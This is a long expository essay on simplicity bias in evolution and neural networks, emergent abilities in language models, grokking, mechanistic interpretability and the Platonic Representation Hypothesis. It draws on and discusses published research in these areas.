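A population can spread along a network while keeping a form that works. A 55-unit RNA has $55 \times 3 = 165$ neighbours that differ from it by one unit. As the population moves along the network, it comes within one mutation of different sequences, some with new shapes. In Quanta Magazine's *Andreas Wagner Pursues the Secrets to Evolutionary Success* (2023), Wagner explains that this is how populations can stumble on new forms they couldn't otherwise reach.

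### Wagner's library and Pigliucci's reply

Wagner compares the possible sequences to a library that contains every possible text. He calls such libraries mathematical concepts and concludes that life's creativity comes from a source "older than life, and perhaps older than time", a view he says is Platonism.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci replied in Nautilus that "the library doesn't exist before natural selection 'walks' through it". He prefers to imagine a library that life creates, and partly destroys, as it evolves. He also rejects Wagner's suggestion that to be a snake is to be an instance of the form of the snake. Snakes evolved gradually from lizards, through species that still had hind legs, and their descendants may look quite different.

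Pigliucci is right about snakes, and right that the library isn't a collection of physical objects, since $10^{130}$ proteins would need far more atoms than the observable universe contains. But a biologist can give a folding program an RNA sequence that has never existed and find its shape and those of its 165 neighbours. These shapes don't depend on whether evolution has ever reached the sequence. Wagner is also right that selection needs connections between working sequences, because if every mutation ruined a working molecule, a population couldn't evolve from one working molecule to another.

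All of this follows from the four units and the way they bond, just as the steady states of a ring of genes follow from its connections. Wagner's discovery about the networks therefore doesn't depend on his Platonism. Some advocates of intelligent design go further and cite Wagner's and Levin's work as evidence of purpose in nature. *Intelligent Design advocates buy into Platonic nonsense* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) points out that neither man claims this, and that an ability to correct accidents of development could evolve.

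### A bound on how often a form arises

The networks differ enormously in size. More than half of RNA sequences 55 units long fold into only about 0.1 per cent of the shapes. Random mutations will therefore produce a few shapes often and most shapes hardly ever. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, proposed a way to predict which forms can be common.

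The idea resembles a monkey typing at random on a typewriter with $M$ keys. If the monkey types 1,000 characters, the probability that it types "01" exactly 500 times in a row is $1/M^{1000}$. But if a computer runs what the monkey types as a program, the monkey only needs to type a short instruction to print "01" 500 times. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) gives a 21-character instruction, which the monkey types with probability $1/M^{21}$. A long string with no pattern has no such short program.

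Dingle and colleagues apply this to any *map*, meaning a fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs. RNA folding is a map from sequences to shapes. If someone picks the inputs at random, the probability of each output $x$ has an approximate upper limit:

$$P(x) \le 2^{-aK(x)-b}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of inputs that produce $x$, and $K(x)$ is the complexity of $x$ in bits. Ideally, $K(x)$ would be the *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, but no procedure can calculate that for every $x$. Researchers therefore estimate it, usually with a method similar to file compression, which gives a low value to anything with repeated patterns. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $x$. The constant $a$, usually between 0.1 and 10, sets how fast the limit falls as complexity rises. The constant $b$ moves the whole limit up or down, and Dingle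 and colleagues set it to 0 when they have no further information.

If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, an output that needs 10 bits has a probability of at most $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. For an output that needs 30 bits, the limit is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. The 20 extra bits lower the limit by a factor of about a million. For 55-unit RNA, Dingle and colleagues estimated that $a$ was 0.32, so 20 extra bits lower the limit by a factor of only about 84.

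### Why the bound holds, and when it fails

The reasoning behind the bound uses the same link between probability and description length as the test for general accounts. Anyone who knows the map can work out the probability of every output, so for them the shortest description of $x$ can't be much longer than the code that its probability allows:

$$K(x \mid \text{map}) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(x)} + c$$

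where $c$ is a constant. Rearranging gives $P(x) \le 2^{-K(x \mid \text{map}) + c}$. If the map itself is simple, knowing it hardly shortens the description of a complicated output, so we can replace $K(x \mid \text{map})$ with $K(x)$. The final step, from true complexity to an estimate with the constants $a$ and $b$, is an assumption that Dingle and colleagues tested rather than proved.

The map has to be simple for simple outputs to be likelier. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a table of 1,024 random entries, each 1 or −1, and turns the results back into bits. Some outputs were much likelier than others, but the table's random entries determined which ones, so the common outputs weren't simpler. When the researchers instead filled a table by repeatedly shifting one simple row, the common outputs were simple.

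Simplicity bias also requires many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and outputs whose complexity can be measured accurately. A short program can generate the digits of $\pi$, for example, but they appear random when their complexity is measured by compression. According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, researchers have yet to determine exactly which systems show the bias.

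The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple output can also be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports that outputs with probabilities far below the limit come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs together can't be very common. A random input will therefore usually produce an output with a probability near the limit, even if most possible outputs are not near it.

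### RNA and protein complexes in nature

The bound describes random inputs, but living things have been through selection. Johnston and colleagues tested whether the bias is still visible in nature. RNA of 30 units has about three million possible shapes. The researchers found only 17,603 of these among 40,554 natural sequences from a database, with a strong tendency towards simple ones. They then estimated how often each shape would arise from random sequences, and these frequencies had a correlation of 0.71 with the natural ones. For RNA of 100 units, they had to group the shapes into broad types, and the correlation was 0.92.

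They also studied 34,287 protein structures, including many in which several proteins stick together. They measured a structure's complexity by how many kinds of sticky patch it needs. Six copies of the same protein can form a ring with just two kinds of patch, which fit each other, while a chain of six different proteins needs ten. The most common structures in the database need few kinds of patch, and most are highly symmetric.

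Johnston and colleagues tested whether the bias could make symmetric structures common even if they worked no better than others. They simulated the evolution of shapes built from square tiles that stick together, and gave every 16-tile shape the same fitness. The 17 most symmetric 16-tile shapes are about a millionth of the 13,079,255 possible, but they made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the simulated populations.

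This easily meets the requirement that a general account make some outcomes more likely than others. Identifying a shape would take about 23.6 bits if all the shapes were equally likely, but only about 5.8 bits for each of those 17 if they shared their 30 per cent equally.

A form that arises often can take over a population before a rarer, slightly better one has appeared. Johnston and colleagues conclude that this is the main reason protein complexes are symmetric. The simulation shows that symmetry can evolve without selection for it, but it doesn't rule out that real proteins benefited from being symmetric. The RNA result is better evidence, because how often a shape occurs among random sequences predicts how common it is in nature.

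The bias also appears in a model of the yeast cell cycle with 156 adjustable quantities. Johnston and colleagues set these at random five million times and recorded how the amount of one key molecule rose and fell. The pattern found in real yeast was the simplest they saw and the most likely to arise.

It is harder to test whether the same is true of whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are branching figures that a computer draws from a few numerical "genes". But the paper notes that real development is harder to analyse and that there is less data on it. Johnston and colleagues add that the bias may be weak for traits that many genes each affect slightly.

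### Setting a neural network at random

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, and its behaviour depends on numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters produces a function, so we can treat the network as a map from parameters to functions. Training changes the parameters until the network gives the right answers to a set of examples, but we can also set them at random and see which function results.

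Consider a single neuron with two inputs. It starts with a number $b$, adds $w_1$ if the first input is on and $w_2$ if the second is on, and turns on if the total is above zero. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ each be 1 or −1, and let $b$ have one of four values. This gives 16 settings:

| $w_1, w_2$ | $b = -1.5$ | $b = -0.5$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | On if both inputs are on | On if either is on | Always on | Always on |
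| 1, −1 | Always off | On if only the first is on | Off if only the second is on | Always on |
| −1, 1 | Always off | On if only the second is on | Off if only the first is on | Always on |
| −1, −1 | Always off | Always off | On if neither is on | Off if both are on |

There are also 16 possible functions of two inputs, but the settings produce only ten of them. Four settings give "always on", four give "always off", and the other eight each give a different function. No setting copies the first input, although that is a very simple function, so even here a simple output can be rare.

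Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this with a much larger network that had seven inputs, each on or off. The inputs have $2^7 = 128$ combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Across ten billion random settings, some functions came up over and over, and all the common ones were simple. If every function were equally likely, that many settings would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. A curve that fitted the results suggested that the most common function had a probability of about 1 per cent and that the rarest was about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. The estimate for the rarest functions is an extrapolation, since nobody could sample enough settings to see them.

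### Why the bias helps with simple data

The bias may help to explain why neural networks can do well on new data even though they can fit their training examples in a huge number of ways. Modern networks often have this flexibility because they have more parameters than training examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and others trained image-recognition networks on randomly chosen labels, and the networks learned nearly all of them, although the labels had no relation to the images. Yet the same networks do well on new images after training on correct labels.

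Suppose a network with seven binary inputs learns the right yes-or-no answers for 64 of the 128 possible combinations. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit those answers, one for every way of answering the other 64, and most are no better than guessing on the rest. If the network tends to find simple functions and the right function is simple, it has a much better chance of answering the rest correctly.

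To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, weakened the bias by widening the spread of starting parameters in a type of network where this makes complex functions more common. After training, these networks made many more mistakes on new inputs than networks with the stronger bias when the function they had to learn was simple. Both kinds did badly when the function was very complex.

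Even the weaker bias was strong by ordinary standards, because it made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function. But the number of functions also grows very fast with complexity. There are roughly $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the probability of getting some function of complexity $K$ is proportional to

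$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. When $\alpha = 0.9$, a complexity of 120 is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely as a complexity of 20. The ordinary networks had $\alpha$ close to 1. Mingard and colleagues used these probabilities to predict which levels of complexity training would reach, and the predictions matched the trained networks well.

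In networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs of objects, a wider spread of starting parameters again led to more complex functions and more mistakes. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the results show a similar pattern but do not confirm the prediction.

### Whether simplicity is what matters

In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data. Older theorems instead connect success to a small or inflexible *set* of functions. The complexity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of good method.

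A theorem that Valle Pérez and colleagues use helps to show what is at issue. Suppose a learner picks a function that fits $m$ examples, and picks among such functions in proportion to how often random parameters produce them. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that random parameters fit all the examples, and let $\varepsilon$ be the expected share of mistakes on new ones. Then, except with a small probability $\delta$,

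$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

With 1,000 examples that have yes-or-no answers and $\delta = 0.05$, if random parameters fit the examples with probability $P(S) = 2^{-20}$, the learner should make mistakes on at most about 2.4 per cent of new cases. If every set of answers is equally likely, $P(S)$ is $2^{-1000}$ and the limit is about 51 per cent, which is useless because random guessing has an error rate of 50 per cent.

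This theorem depends on whether random parameters often produce the answers in the data, and simplicity doesn't appear in it. The simplicity bias makes such answers likely if the data are simple, but whether they are simple is a fact about the data, as Sterkenburg and colleagues say. They cite work by Damien Teney and others that found the usual bias suits image recognition but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) also doubts that the bias approximates a single ideal preference for simplicity, and calls the discovery of the bias only a starting point.

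This is a fair correction to the broader claims about Occam's razor, but it doesn't undermine the experiment by Mingard and colleagues, who explicitly say that the bias has to match the structure of the data.

### How much training adds

The theorem assumes that training picks functions in roughly the proportions that random parameters would. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared the two directly in small networks whose parameters were all 1 or −1. They estimated how well a typical random setting that fits all the training images does on new images, then trained the same networks by gradient descent, the usual method of improving the parameters step by step. For one network that recognised handwritten digits, the accuracies were:

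| Training images | Random parameters that fit | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

There are ten digits, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Random parameters do far better than that, which supports the idea that much of a network's ability to generalise comes from its design. But training clearly helps too. Pakman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage generally shrinks as the data grow, and in percentage points it does. For this network, however, the ratio of mistakes grew. Random parameters made 1.7 times as many mistakes as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. When the same network was used on pictures of clothing, the ratio fell from about 1.7 to 1.4.

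How well a network generalises can also depend on its shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that in some simple settings, random parameters that fit the data generalise worse as a network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping parameters small during training already creates a strong preference for simple functions, meaning those with short programs.

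### What the bias leaves open

If the map from inputs to forms is simple and the inputs are random, we can derive a limit on how often each form arises. If the data are also simple, we can see why a network that fits them is likely to do well on new cases. The calculation uses only the inputs, the map and the lengths of descriptions, so believing in a separate realm of forms wouldn't change the probabilities.

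The bias doesn't determine which forms are useful. In the tile simulation, Johnston and colleagues had to set 16-tile shapes as the fittest, and the bias only affected which of those shapes evolved. A simple RNA shape may arise constantly and still be of no use to the cell.

The bias also doesn't explain how an ability works. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so we can't work out which neurons do what just from knowing that the function is simple. Mingard and colleagues think that training probably contributes much more to the abilities of large language models, including some that seem to appear suddenly as the models grow.

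Still, this is closer to the ordered space Levin wants than anything he has yet derived from his own proposal. Forms can be ordered by their complexity in bits, and how near one form is to another can be measured by the information needed to describe the second given the first. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* relates this measure to the chance that a mutation turns the first form into the second.

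Nobody has applied any of this to xenobots. To do so, a biologist would have to identify what varies at random between patches of frog skin, and find a way to write the resulting shapes and movements as strings of bits. Balls and circular paths are very simple, so the bias toward simplicity might partly explain why both are common. But lying still is simpler than swimming in a circle, so the bias doesn't explain why xenobots swim at all.

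## Abilities that appear in language models as they grow

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Around 2020 researchers noticed that large models could do some things that smaller ones could not do at all. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have.

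One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but versions with 13 billion parameters or more did clearly better than chance. Google's LaMDA did so only from 68 billion. Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, with a similar design but 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing.

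The word "emergent" was useful here as a warning that abilities can appear only in larger models. Someone who knew this would have been slower to conclude that networks like GPT-3 could never pass the test. But the word doesn't explain how PaLM passed. On this definition, "PaLM can do it because the ability is emergent" means only that PaLM can do it and smaller models can't. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that there were few compelling explanations of why such abilities appear as they do.

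### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability $p$ whatever happens at the others, and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. The model then succeeds with probability $p^{10}$:

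| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 50 to 80 per cent adds 11 points to the score, while raising it from 80 to 95 per cent, half as large an improvement, adds 49.

The same effect could account for much of the jump in addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* cites scores on three-digit sums of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. If the model gets each of an answer's three digits right or wrong independently, its accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Per tenfold increase in size, the score for whole answers rises three times as fast from the second model to the third as from the first to the second, while the accuracy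 per digit rises more slowly over the second step than the first. Real digits aren't independent, since one forgotten carry can spoil an answer, but the score could still have jumped without an abrupt change in the model.

Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found this kind of gradual improvement when they gave credit for partly correct sums. Their result undermines the claim that nobody could have predicted the ability. It also shows that we learn little about a model from the 2022 definition, because an ability can stop being emergent when somebody changes the scoring.

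All-or-nothing scoring does not explain why the accuracy per step rises. Wei and colleagues had already made this objection when they considered the effect of such scoring. They added that some jumps occur on multiple-choice questions, where there is no chain of steps to get right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 study, found a similar problem. It plotted results on two multiple-choice exams against *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The models began to improve only once their loss fell below a certain level, even when the researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of counting right answers. Scoring therefore explains the shape of the curve for some of the jumps, but it does not explain the ability itself.

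### What the word should require

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue that researchers need more than a surprising score to call an ability emergent. They should find a simpler description of what happens inside the network that predicts its behaviour without tracking every parameter. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained rules do something similar for cellular automata.

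Krakauer and colleagues list five kinds of evidence, and think the word usually fits when at least some of them are present:

- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows
- an abrupt change, like freezing, that brings a new organisation with it
- a compressed internal description that the system actually uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for recording regularities
- skills learned on one task that work on different ones

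They also distinguish two sources of order. In what they call "knowledge-out", order comes from the interaction of simple, nearly identical parts, as when a quartz crystal produces a voltage under pressure. A language model is "knowledge-in", because training adjusts each parameter separately to fit an enormous body of text. If that text contains an ability in some form, training may have programmed it in. A sudden jump in ability wouldn't rule this out, since an ordinary program can also fail completely until someone writes its last line.

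One candidate for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues consider is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of legal moves. Researchers found what looked like a compact representation of the board inside it, though nobody had described a board to it. Krakauer and colleagues remain cautious because another study instead found many separate rules of thumb, and because the evidence that the network relied on the representation was weak.

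This use of the word is much better than the 2022 definition because it commits the speaker to a claim that others can check. But only the simpler description, once somebody has found it, explains the ability.

### A network that adds by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives such a description for a small network that does modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours, so $100 + 20$ gives 7. The network was a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the $113^2 = 12{,}769$ possible sums.

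The network soon got all its training sums right but nearly all other sums wrong, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to answer the others correctly. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*, and it looks like a clear example of an ability appearing without warning.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the parameters do. The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were a position on a dial. For a whole number $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $2\pi ka/113$. Rotating by the angle for $a$ and then by the angle for $b$ gives the angle for $a+b$, and a full turn changes nothing, so the dial takes care of the clock arithmetic. The network combines the angles using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

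$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network used five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The network needs several dials because a single dial can't reliably separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For example, with $k = 14$, an answer that is 8 too high is off by $14 \times 8 = 112$ steps on a dial of 113. That is one step short of a full turn, so its cosine is 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. With $k = 35$, the same error lands almost opposite the right answer, and the cosine is −0.990. If all five dials count equally, the wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right one scores 5.

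The researchers tested this account by interfering with the network. It performed much worse when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and slightly better when they removed all the others. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change. The account is the kind of description Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because it predicts the network's answers while ignoring most of the detail.

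The account also explains the delay. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how much its training answers depended on them. The rotating mechanism began to form after about 1,400 passes and grew gradually while performance on new sums stayed poor. Training penalised large parameters, and the rotating mechanism needs smaller ones than the memorised answers do. The sudden success came when the penalty removed the remaining memorised answers. Without the penalty or something similar, the network never learned to do new sums.

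Two later papers show how far the explanation reaches. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings had produced different mechanisms for the same task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the explanation to multiplication, for which earlier researchers had thought networks used a different and much messier method. On a clock with 7 hours, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

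| Power of 3 | $3^0$ | $3^1$ | $3^2$ | $3^3$ | $3^4$ | $3^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the clock | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

In arithmetic modulo 7, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$. To multiply them, we can add the exponents and look up $3^5$, which is 5. This matches the usual product, 12, which is 5 more than 7. A network that represents numbers by their exponents can therefore multiply by adding, which it can do with rotations. Understanding one ability led researchers to the next, and Levin thinks a catalogue of emergent facts can't do that.

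### Seeing an ability before it arrives

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues could follow the mechanism as it formed, but they couldn't predict when the network would start to succeed. Work published in 2026 has made progress on predicting when language models gain one simple ability, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, a model with this ability will predict "Lovelace" next.

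A transformer can repeat a phrase from earlier in a text by using *attention heads*, parts that determine which earlier words affect the next prediction. One head links each word to the word before it. When a name such as "Ada" appears again, another head uses those links to find the word that followed it last time and copies that word.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of public models with ten versions of each size, each trained from different random starting parameters. They tested whether a model given the numbers 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8 would predict 9 next. Models of the same size learned this at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never did, but all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models are more likely to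 learn the ability and usually learn it earlier, but size doesn't determine exactly when.

Baherwani and colleagues then took a saved copy of a model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns from just after. Changing 16 attention heads restored most of the missing performance. By Woodward's standard this explains the jump well, because it identifies something researchers can change to make the ability appear earlier.

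*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when small transformers will become able to copy, using the earlier formation of an attention head that links neighbouring words. Howe trained 30 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The ability to copy appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training, typically 975 steps after the head formed. Howe used half of the networks to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and copying appeared within that window in all 15 of the others. The loss predicted the order in which the networks learned to copy just as well, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning.

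Howe fixed the rule before testing it on new cases. It was right for all ten networks of a different width and for nine out of ten trained on a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms for networks whose training text had all repetition removed so that they couldn't learn to copy. Howe then designed a language in which linking neighbouring words was useful for another reason. The rule gave ten false alarms on ten networks that could not learn to copy. All ten disappeared when the rule also required the first signs of copying to appear together with the link.

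The fixed wait of 975 steps turned out not to be general either, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 networks, a proportion worked better:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{sign}}$$

If the sign appears at step 5,000, the ability should follow at about step 5,950. This rule held in a further test on five new networks.

Forecasts like these are strong evidence against the idea that abrupt abilities are inherently unpredictable. But the networks were small, and the forecasts depend on knowing the mechanism, as the false alarms show. Howe could watch for the early sign only because earlier researchers had worked out how copying works. There is no known sign to watch for when nobody has thought of the ability yet.

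### How hard a complete account has proved

The modular-addition network had only one layer and one task, yet taking it apart required a great deal of manual work. Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to do the same for its language models, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Another is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so the team sees an urgent need for tools that detect unwanted behaviour from a model's internal activity.

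Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more optimistic. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, a complete account may be closer than it looked, but researchers would still have to work out how the neurons together produce an ability such as writing a proof.

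A computer derives a language model's output from its parameters and input every time someone uses the model, so the model's abilities are not brute facts. As with the R pentomino, the derivation is long, and researchers don't yet know how much of it they can shorten.

### Do models converge on the same picture?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes it, networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even when some learn from pictures and others from text, which suggests that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If each model instead had its own way of representing the world, researchers would have to start again with every new one.

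A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space. To compare an image model with a language model, researchers show the image model a thousand pictures and the language model the matching captions. For each item, they find the ten nearest items in each model and count how many the two models have in common. Two unrelated arrangements would share about 0.1 items on average, since $10 \times 10/999 \approx 0.1$. The count is higher if the models arrange items similarly, for example if both put the frog near the toad and the newt.

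High similarity scores between models can be misleading. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models tend to have more layers, so their best match tends to be higher by chance alone, just as the highest of ten dice averages 5.8 while a single die averages 3.5. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the scores when items are matched at random. After the correction, most of the growth in similarity between whole arrangements disappeared. Larger models still had more near neighbours in common, but the distances to those neighbours did not become more similar.

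Others dispute what this result means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast isn't simply between small neighbourhoods and the whole. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a best match over layers can itself remove a trend, so whether whole arrangements converge remains open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about what the models converge to. That description seems too strong for whole arrangements, but the agreement about near neighbours remained after a serious attempt to explain it away.

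Despite its name, the hypothesis gives little support to Levin's Platonic space. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes Huh's view that images and text are projections of one underlying reality, like shadows of the same object. A language model can learn that frogs are like toads because people write similar things about them, and an image model can learn it because they look alike. Both kinds of data come from real frogs and toads, so the models' agreement has an ordinary common cause. The same would apply if models resembled brains, because brains learn from the same world.

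*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends the modest reading that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever produces their data, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. Levin's theory would need an even larger inference, because the space he proposes is not physical.

Researchers could help separate the two ideas by training image models and language models on an invented world in which frogs look like lorries and the captions describe them that way. If models converge on the statistics behind their data, both kinds should represent frogs as similar to lorries. A more interesting result for Levin would be if models trained on unrelated worlds kept arriving at the same detailed structure, although researchers would first have to rule out simplicity bias and the networks' shared design as explanations.
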